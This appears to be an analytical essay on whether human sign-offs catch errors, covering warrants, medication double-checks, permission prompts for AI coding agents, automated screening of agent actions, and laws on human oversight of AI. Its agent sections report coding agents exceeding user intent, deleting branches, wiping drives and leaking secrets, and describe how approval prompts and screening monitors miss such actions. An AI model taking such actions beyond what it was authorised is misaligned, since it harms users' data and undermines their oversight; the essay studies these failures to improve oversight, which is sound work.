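Extra time can't fix a one-sided file either. A judge reviewing a search warrant application hears only from the police, and the person whose home would be searched doesn't know about it. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. The judge who approved the warrant reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes, and investigators later concluded that officers had lied under oath to get it. A slower reader might have noticed how thin the evidence was. But even an hour's reading won't expose a lie that is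 consistent with the rest of the file, so the judge needs another source of information.

Some critics say electronic warrants are too easy to request. Tech Policy Press' *electronic warrants undermine our rights* argues that the trouble of visiting a judge used to discourage officers from applying without strong grounds. Applications in Utah did rise, from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 in January 2020, though changes in the law and the spread of digital evidence probably contributed. The old inconvenience may have improved the applications, but it doesn't seem to have made judges read them for longer. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings, conducted before the change, found that the median proceeding took two minutes and twelve seconds.

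### When one feature undermines another

Making signers personally liable is an obvious response to findings like these, but none of the studies tested it, so its effects can only be inferred. Judging by the earlier model, it can easily go wrong, because a frightened signer can avoid examining a request by either signing or refusing it unread.

Keep *p*, *d*, *L* and *c* from that model (the chance of a fault, the chance that looking reveals it, the signer's loss from approving it, and the cost of looking). Let *R* be what a refusal costs her, and *f* the share of sound requests she wrongly refuses after examining them. Her average loss per request is then

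- signing unread: *pL*
- refusing unread: *R*
- examining: *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]*R*

Suppose one request in a thousand is faulty, examining a request takes half an hour and finds 80% of faults, she loses five hours when she refuses one, and *f* is 1%. If she would lose less than about 690 hours by approving a faulty request, she does best to sign everything unread. Between 690 and about 22,200 hours, she should examine each request. Above that, she should refuse everything unread, because examining requests would still leave too much risk.

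Now suppose that examination finds only 10% of faults, because the file is one-sided or she doesn't understand it. No penalty makes examination worthwhile. She signs everything until *L* reaches 5,000 hours and refuses everything after that. The figures are invented, but in general, the less a signer can find by looking, the narrower the range of penalties that will make her look. An institution should therefore give its approvers better information and training before it threatens them with penalties.

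Liability can also produce paperwork without scrutiny. If a court accepts a completed form as proof of care, as many American judges did in job discrimination cases, a heavier penalty gives the signer more reason to complete the form, which protects her even if she examines nothing. The export rules on "willful avoidance of facts" are a better model in this respect because they treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, though prosecutors would still have to show that the signer avoided the facts on purpose.

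Holding people to account for delay may make their decisions worse. US federal courts publish a "six-month list" of judges with overdue decisions. *Unwarranted Warrants?* cites studies that found the list speeds judges up. One of them, which de Figueiredo co-wrote, suggests that quality suffers, while another found mixed results on mistakes.

Measurement can become a ritual too. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low on planted images, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores. That gives screeners a reason to learn to recognise the planted images. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The instant feedback may also be dangerous, because a screener who suspects a bag and is told that no image was planted may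 wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. For reasons like these, the researchers want airports to keep running covert tests with real objects.

The Utah researchers warn that a minimum review time would keep police waiting without necessarily making judges read. They prefer random audits in which another judge reviews an hour's worth of decisions, and cite tax experiments in which the threat of an audit made people more careful. Nobody seems to have tried this with warrants. Asking judges to assess themselves is a poor substitute, since they were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute.

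Independence and competence can also conflict. An outside board that approves code is more independent than a colleague, but may understand the code less well. Random audits are one way to get some of both, because the colleague still makes the decision and an outsider checks a sample.

### When to abolish a sign-off

Some sign-offs are not worth repairing, most clearly those where the approver couldn't find a fault even by trying and can't reasonably be given the information or skill to do so. Before removing one, an institution should check whether it serves another purpose, such as making requesters prepare or recording a choice that belongs to the signer. If it doesn't, it mostly reassures people who might otherwise have looked for faults themselves.

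Even a sign-off that catches faults can take more time than it is worth. At the rates in the older comparison, hospitals prevented roughly one medication error per 1,160 double-checks. If each check took a second nurse two minutes, that would be about 39 hours of nursing per error prevented. Most hospitals would think that time justified for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but not for a mild painkiller.

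The only evidence on whether hospitals should limit double-checking to dangerous drugs suggests that they should not. It comes from *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units caring for newborn babies, which compared how units check medicines during preparation with how many errors they report.

| Second check during preparation | Units reporting five or more errors a year |
|---|---|
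| All drugs | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| High-alert drugs only | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| None | 9 of 24 (38%) |

It is hard to believe that selective checking causes errors, because it would then have to be worse than no checking. Units that treat sicker babies, or that report errors more honestly, may also be the ones that check only dangerous drugs. The survey is a reason to test selective checking before relying on it, but little reason to check everything.

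Sometimes an institution can stop asking people repeatedly and still leave them the choice. If one browser setting replaced cookie banners, for example, people could still refuse tracking without having to do so on every site. But a sign-off can't be abolished when the decision belongs by right to the approver, as with consent to surgery, no matter how few people read the form. Warrants can't be abolished either, because they exist to keep the police from authorising their own searches.

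The safest way to find out whether a sign-off matters is to suspend it in some places and compare the results. A hospital in Victoria, Australia, let one nurse check medicines that had previously needed two. Over seven months it recorded four administration errors, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. These numbers are so small that the true error rate could have fallen by 80% or nearly quadrupled. Detecting a change as large as the one in the older comparison would take about 54,000 medicines in each group.

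The error counts also relied on staff reports. A second nurse is a witness as well as a checker, so removing her could make reported errors fall while actual errors rise. A fair test would randomly choose which wards drop the second check and have outside observers count errors on every ward.

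## How closely do people check the AI actions they approve?

People approve most of what an AI agent asks to do, including many things they should refuse. In the largest direct test, most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, even when it came early in the session. People did better in two smaller studies, one that described the agent's actions in plain language and one that showed programmers their earlier mistakes. When physicians worked with a failing AI, forming an opinion before seeing its answer did not help them.

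### What the approver sees

A coding agent consists of a language model, which proposes steps, and a program called a harness, which carries them out. The harness checks each proposed step against its rules. It usually runs harmless steps automatically, but before riskier ones it stops and shows the user the command. The user can approve it, refuse it, or approve it along with all similar commands in future. A session can involve hundreds of steps (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

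Reading a command often isn't enough to judge it. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. Sometimes the command is clear but its safety depends on what the user meant. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. So in the earlier model of what looking is worth to a signer, the chance that examination reveals a fault (*d*) is low for many commands unless the user investigates further.

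Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules approving some commands in advance, often broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still answered, so it leaves out the actions that went ahead without a human decision.

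Anthropic now leaves most of these decisions to an automated screening system called auto mode, which allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver. The harness still allows harmless steps, and it allows edits inside the project because the user can review those later. A language model screens everything else. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence its decision. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length about anything it has flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

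### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

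The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Given the sample size, chance could move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Automated screening blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the screening disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by each alone, and by neither.

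| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Screening blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Screening allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the screening blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The screening and the testers therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

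Testers were also less likely to refuse dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation or falling vigilance, but Anthropic does not report randomizing when the command appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the beginning.

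Fatigue explains little of the overall result, even if it caused the whole decline. If testers had kept refusing 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have approved about 874 of them instead of 910, or about 4% fewer. By that estimate, a shorter session or more frequent breaks would have prevented few of the dangerous approvals.

The cause of the rest is less clear. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so by the earlier model they had little to gain from examining a command. Some may have noticed the danger but approved the command anyway, reasonably assuming that nothing in a test environment mattered. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose, but they also know that nobody is watching, and they want to finish. Asking the testers afterwards what they remembered of the command would have helped show which of them had noticed the danger.

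Anthropic does not report how many sound requests the testers or the screening refused in this experiment. It does report that in an earlier test on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, the screening blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. The screening also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

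The result favours a product that Anthropic sells. Automated screening lets agents work longer without interruption, which makes them more useful to customers and probably increases their use. That is a reason for another organisation to repeat the experiment, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest design flaws to explain. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the April version of the screening on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

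### Did real sessions go better with screening?

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model rated the harm in each session. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated screening.

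Users chose whether to approve actions manually, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when an agent is changing important live systems. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval where a mistake could do the most damage, which could produce a gap like this even if both methods worked equally well.

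The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged screened sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, both would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. Randomly assigning willing customers to either mode for a month would avoid both problems.

### Why do people refuse plans more often than commands?

Claude Code users refuse 3% of the prompts for individual commands but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely.

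People may check plans more closely than commands, because a plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents present their requests and finds that plans and previews of file changes give approvers the most information, while the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives them the least. People who ask for a plan also probably intend to read it, and they see far fewer plans than commands.

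But the two refusal rates could differ this much even if people read plans and commands equally carefully. If 39% of plans misunderstood what the user wanted and 3% of commands were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would refuse them at exactly those rates. Refusing a plan also causes little disruption, since the agent has not started and can simply revise it. Much of the 39% may be ordinary discussion about how to do the job.

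Developers' accounts fit this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, of whom 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a poor approach. Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user can reject a plan for solving the wrong problem without checking whether any of its steps are dangerous.

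A fair comparison would put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a single-command prompt, then measure how often people catch it in each. People might miss it more often in the plan, since one bad line among 30 sensible ones is easy to overlook. Even a careful reader of the plan can't check commands the agent hasn't chosen yet.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. Developers were most careful with actions that read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review, compared with 36% for actions that connected to the internet or outside tools.

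Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. The careful reviewers may have expected to catch any problem in the finished code, but a command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger without changing any code. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

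Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many prompts they face. Other differences could still explain the gap. More worryingly, developers working on systems whose failure could hurt someone reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types.

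These are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample. People who skip prompts can also still pay attention to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may watch the general direction of the work instead of judging every step. That could be a sensible use of their attention, but it is poor protection against a single command that does immediate damage.

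### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

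Among the cases of harm and the demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent wiped an entire drive. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described harm that was at least partly permanent.

Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and a few cases involved both problems. Model mistakes contributed to 168 cases and harness failures to 218, and most cases had more than one cause.

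Most of the failures of human review therefore happened because nobody was reviewing. Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch prompts off because the requests are constant and uninformative. That is plausible, but the reports alone can't establish it, since some of these users might have switched off even rare and clear prompts. The researchers also had no separate category for users who approved an obviously dangerous command, the mistake that Anthropic tested.

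Public reports are a poor guide to how often approvers fail. Someone who loses a year's work may well post about it, but reading a prompt and refusing it usually leaves nothing to report. The 290 cases show that serious damage happens and how, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate because they don't include the times an approver caught the problem.

### Studies in which people caught more

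Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described every action in plain language, including any money or personal data involved.

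The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were evidently telling the two apart. Their answers also depended on the stakes. They refused a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to the airport only 12% of the time.

Plain language may partly explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers, but the studies differ in other ways. More than a third of the requests in Yan's study deserved refusal, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session, and people miss rare targets more often. Yan's participants also answered only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue.

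Asking people less often did not make them more careful. Another 44 participants answered only 10 prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions, a slightly smaller share than participants who answered all 18 prompts.

Another 35 participants first set rules to allow, forbid or have the assistant ask about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. After adjustment, this group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action. Most of their rules (114 of 140) told the assistant to ask, and when it asked about an unauthorised action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to this group instead of at random, so its members may have differed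 from the others from the start.

Programmers, too, can miss an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39%).

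They were usually confident even when they missed the fault, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of those tasks. Time was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the fault after finding it. People who solved the problem also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. An institution that judged reviewers by their clicks and comments would therefore undervalue some of its best ones.

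After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. Participants' confidence barely changed, so if feedback helped, it didn't do so by making them less sure of themselves.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When the agent's code had just failed its checks, participants fixed the hidden fault in the next task 12 times out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it 1 time out of 11. These numbers are small, but they fit the same researchers' earlier interviews, in which one person said an AI's invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

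Advanced programmers also fixed more of the hidden faults than beginners did (57% versus 17%), though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Confidence may be easier to raise than accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new way of displaying an agent's steps made people more confident in their decisions but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

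### Doctors who approve a machine's conclusions

People also approve an AI's or algorithm's conclusions about a patient, a loan or an insurance claim. In an early example, Cigna doctors signed an algorithm's refusals in batches. ProPublica reported that they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because it reviewed claims only after treatment. Patients whose claims were refused could still have to pay for that treatment themselves.

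Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The next year, California passed a law requiring a doctor or other qualified professional, not an algorithm alone, to decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary. But Cigna's doctors were already signing every refusal, so this requirement alone would not make a professional open the file.

Even physicians who examine a case may not notice that the AI has become less accurate. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* that November. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while the researchers lowered its accuracy in stages from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked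 directly.

A physician who accepted every answer would have scored 90% in the first stage and 0% in the last. The physicians' involvement therefore seems to have lowered accuracy slightly while the AI was mostly right and raised it a great deal once every AI answer was wrong. The 58% is less impressive if the task had only two possible answers, because a physician could then have scored 50% by guessing.

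Some of the physicians had to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to reduce automation bias by giving people their own answer to compare with the AI's. It did not improve their performance. In the last stage they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though with so few physicians the size of that gap is uncertain. The trial also tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems would.

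Other research gives more reason to expect the technique to help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their minds. But deferring less improves a decision only if the person's own judgement is sound. In the last stage of the heart-sound trial, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw on the screen, so many of the physicians' first impressions may also have been wrong. Their accuracy on the same recordings without AI would show whether cognitive forcing had failed or the physicians had no reliable opinion of their own.

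## What do laws require of human approval of AI?

Laws in Europe and the United States increasingly require organisations to have a person who can overrule an AI system. Several also require that person to be competent and have the authority to refuse. None of the laws compared here requires that the person have enough time to examine a case, or requires proof that they catch the system's mistakes. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

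The laws differ in how they treat a refused loan. Suppose Anna applies to a bank for a loan, a scoring program gives her a low score, and a loan officer clicks to confirm the refusal. Like the Cigna doctors, the officer is signing off on a refusal, so Anna is the one who suffers if the officer doesn't check her application.

In the table, "implied" means that regulators or courts are likely to expect something that the legal text doesn't mention.

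| Law | Applies now? | Competence | Information | Enough time | Authority to refuse | Proof that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes | Implied | Implied | No | Implied | No |
| UK privacy law (Articles 22A–22D) | Yes | Implied | Implied | No | Implied | No |
| EU AI Act (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 for loans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
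| California privacy rules | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| California health insurance law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### When a loan officer's click doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

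The judgment of the EU's highest court (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it much harder for a bank to escape the rule by employing somebody to click, which the word "solely" might seem to allow. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, wouldn't disclose what went into the calculation. It added that its clients made the decisions.

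The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

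A person at the bank can still bring a decision outside the scope of Article 22 by intervening, but Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* stresses that the intervention must involve real deliberation and not be "pretended". Regulators agree, and expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Anna's loan officer would therefore have to look at her income and debts as well as her score, and be free to lend to her even if her score is low.

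A careful officer will usually agree with an accurate score, so a bank that nearly always follows the score isn't necessarily rubber-stamping. The judgment depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, and it doesn't settle what happens when officers examine every file but still almost never depart from the score.

The EU may rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission proposed replacing the right with a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so Anna's bank could more easily drop the loan officer. The EU's data protection bodies wanted to keep the ban in principle. Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that a Council draft from May restored the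 wording of a right and moved the point about contracts to a non-binding explanatory passage. These changes are not yet law.

### Britain's lighter version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced them. Article 22A, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling (evaluating a person automatically, as in credit scoring). An officer who confirms whatever a credit score implies would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

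However, failing it has milder consequences than in the EU. British law now generally permits automated decisions unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for human intervention. A British bank could therefore refuse Anna automatically, provided somebody reviewed her case if she asked.

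That may be better for Anna than a ceremonial approval, because a bank that admits its decision was automated has to offer her a review. If a loan officer clicks without looking, the bank may claim it doesn't have to.

### The AI Act and the power to step in

The AI Act places its first duty on the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

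Anna's bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses such a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time to do the job, but the article doesn't mention time.

To comply, the scoring company would have to explain to loan officers what the score can and can't predict, and build in a way to override it. The bank would have to appoint trained officers who were allowed to override the score. But neither article requires an officer to look at Anna's application before the bank turns her down.

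Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a sign-off only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The word "separately" suggests that each person should check the match independently. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in those settings could lead to a wrongful arrest or deportation.

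The Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bank decides how many cases an officer handles and what happens to officers who slow things down. Awareness alone may not do much. In the earlier survey, developers who knew of problems with AI agents weren't more careful.

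The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements weren't ready. The duties for credit assessment, which National Law Review lists among the affected uses, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

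Some systems may never have to comply, because the duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private bank, for example, could in principle keep using an unchanged scoring program from 2026 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendments also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, though Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

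### Two kinds of American law

California's Privacy Protection Agency has adopted rules on automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing, work and healthcare, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. People get advance notice and, in many cases, a choice to opt out or to appeal to a human reviewer. The rules don't apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

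This test is more demanding than the AI Act's because the person must examine the case, not just be able to do so. Anna's officer would fail it if they based the decision on the score alone. But Anna might not benefit, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy, including most of what a lender collects for a consumer loan. The test will matter more to rejected job applicants.

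State health insurance laws go further and reserve certain decisions for a clinician. California's law, in force since January 2025, requires the clinician who refuses, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary to be competent in the clinical issues and to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

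As written, these laws forbid the batch signing that ProPublica reported at Cigna. An equivalent law for loans would require a qualified officer to read Anna's financial history before the bank could refuse her. But to find out whether doctors comply, a regulator would need to check how long their reviews took or test the doctors directly. California limits how long insurers can take to decide, which protects patients from delay but doesn't stop a doctor from deciding in a second.

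### Oversight on paper and errors caught

A bank can meet a legal duty to make oversight possible by having a manual, training records and an override button. To show that oversight catches errors, it would need to know how many of the AI's wrong refusals its officers overturned and how many they let through.

An audit of Michigan's unemployment fraud system found that 44% of the accusations a person had reviewed were still wrong. Even if the state had trained every reviewer and given them full authority to dismiss cases, that error rate could have gone unnoticed until the audit.

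California's insurance law comes closest to requiring measurement. Insurers must periodically review the performance and outcomes of any AI tool they use, but the law doesn't require them to test the clinicians who approve its recommendations. The AI Act could come to require measurement too. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and another article requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance. A strict regulator might conclude that these tests should include the people who oversee the system, but for now that is only a possible reading. McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody has explained how companies should provide the required oversight or how anyone will enforce it.

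Lawmakers have some reason not to demand proof that human reviewers catch mistakes, because the right answer is often unknown. If a bank refuses someone a loan, nobody learns whether she would have repaid it. But the bank could still test its reviewers by planting cases with definite mistakes, such as a credit score based on another person's debts.

Without such measurement, vague duties could lead to the symbolic compliance that Edelman described. European companies have until December 2027 to write oversight policies, which regulators may then accept as proof that the oversight works.

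### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes that the policies provide a false sense of security. Officials can adopt a faulty or unjust algorithm and cite the person supervising it as a safeguard, and the agency and the supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong.

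Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before deploying it. The public could then review that justification. His proposal moves the burden of proof from the individual overseer to the institution.

The evidence on AI agents supports Green's first point, though not uniformly. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, but Yan's participants blocked more than half of the unauthorised actions. Even a low catch rate might be useful if the alternative is no human review.

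His second point depends on what lawmakers would do without the human overseer. If they would forbid the system, an oversight rule that lets it go ahead can leave people worse off. If they would allow it to run unsupervised, even weak oversight probably helps, unless it makes everyone else less careful. Nobody has measured how often each case occurs. Some practitioners recognise the false sense of security. One complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is looking at it.

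The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who also helped coin "liability sponge", uses the related term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an outcome they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash, except that this person protects the system and its makers rather than the driver.

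A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows both the value of the idea and its limits. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, Uber's poor supervision, and the company's failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She wasn't simply a scapegoat, because she had neglected her job, but Uber had made neglect likely by designing a job with long periods of uneventful watching.

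A loan officer could be in a similar position if she had to answer for a discriminatory refusal based on a score she couldn't inspect. The AI Act partly guards against this by aiming its fines at the organisations that supply and use AI systems, but the bank could still discipline her.

### What a person adds even if they miss most errors

Defenders of these rules can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone who has been refused a loan needs to be able to ask why, correct a mistake and get an answer from someone who can change the outcome. OQ had trouble doing this because the credit agency said the lender had made the decision, while the lender generally couldn't explain the score.

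EU law has since made automated decisions easier to challenge. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), summarised in Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the CJEU required organisations to describe the procedure they actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data went into the decision and how. If Anna learns that the bank counted a debt she never had, she can point the reviewer to that error.

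Reviewing complaints may also find errors more efficiently than routine approval does. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and a hurried officer who must sign off on every refusal catches 10% of the mistakes, or 5. Now suppose nobody checks refusals in advance, but 60% of those wrongly refused complain, along with 10% of the others. Reviewers receive 125 complaints, 30 of them justified. If they put right 80% of the justified ones, they correct 24 mistakes.

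The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect reviewers to do better with complaints. Mistakes are much more common among complaints than among all refusals (24% against 5% in this example), and people who complain often supply the missing information. Both *p* and *d* in the earlier model are therefore higher.

This kind of review has limits too. It doesn't help the 20 people in the example who were wrongly refused and never complained, and they may be the ones least able to argue with a bank. It also works only if someone discovers the mistake while the organisation can still undo it. A bank can reconsider Anna's loan, but an organisation can't always restore a database that an AI agent has deleted.

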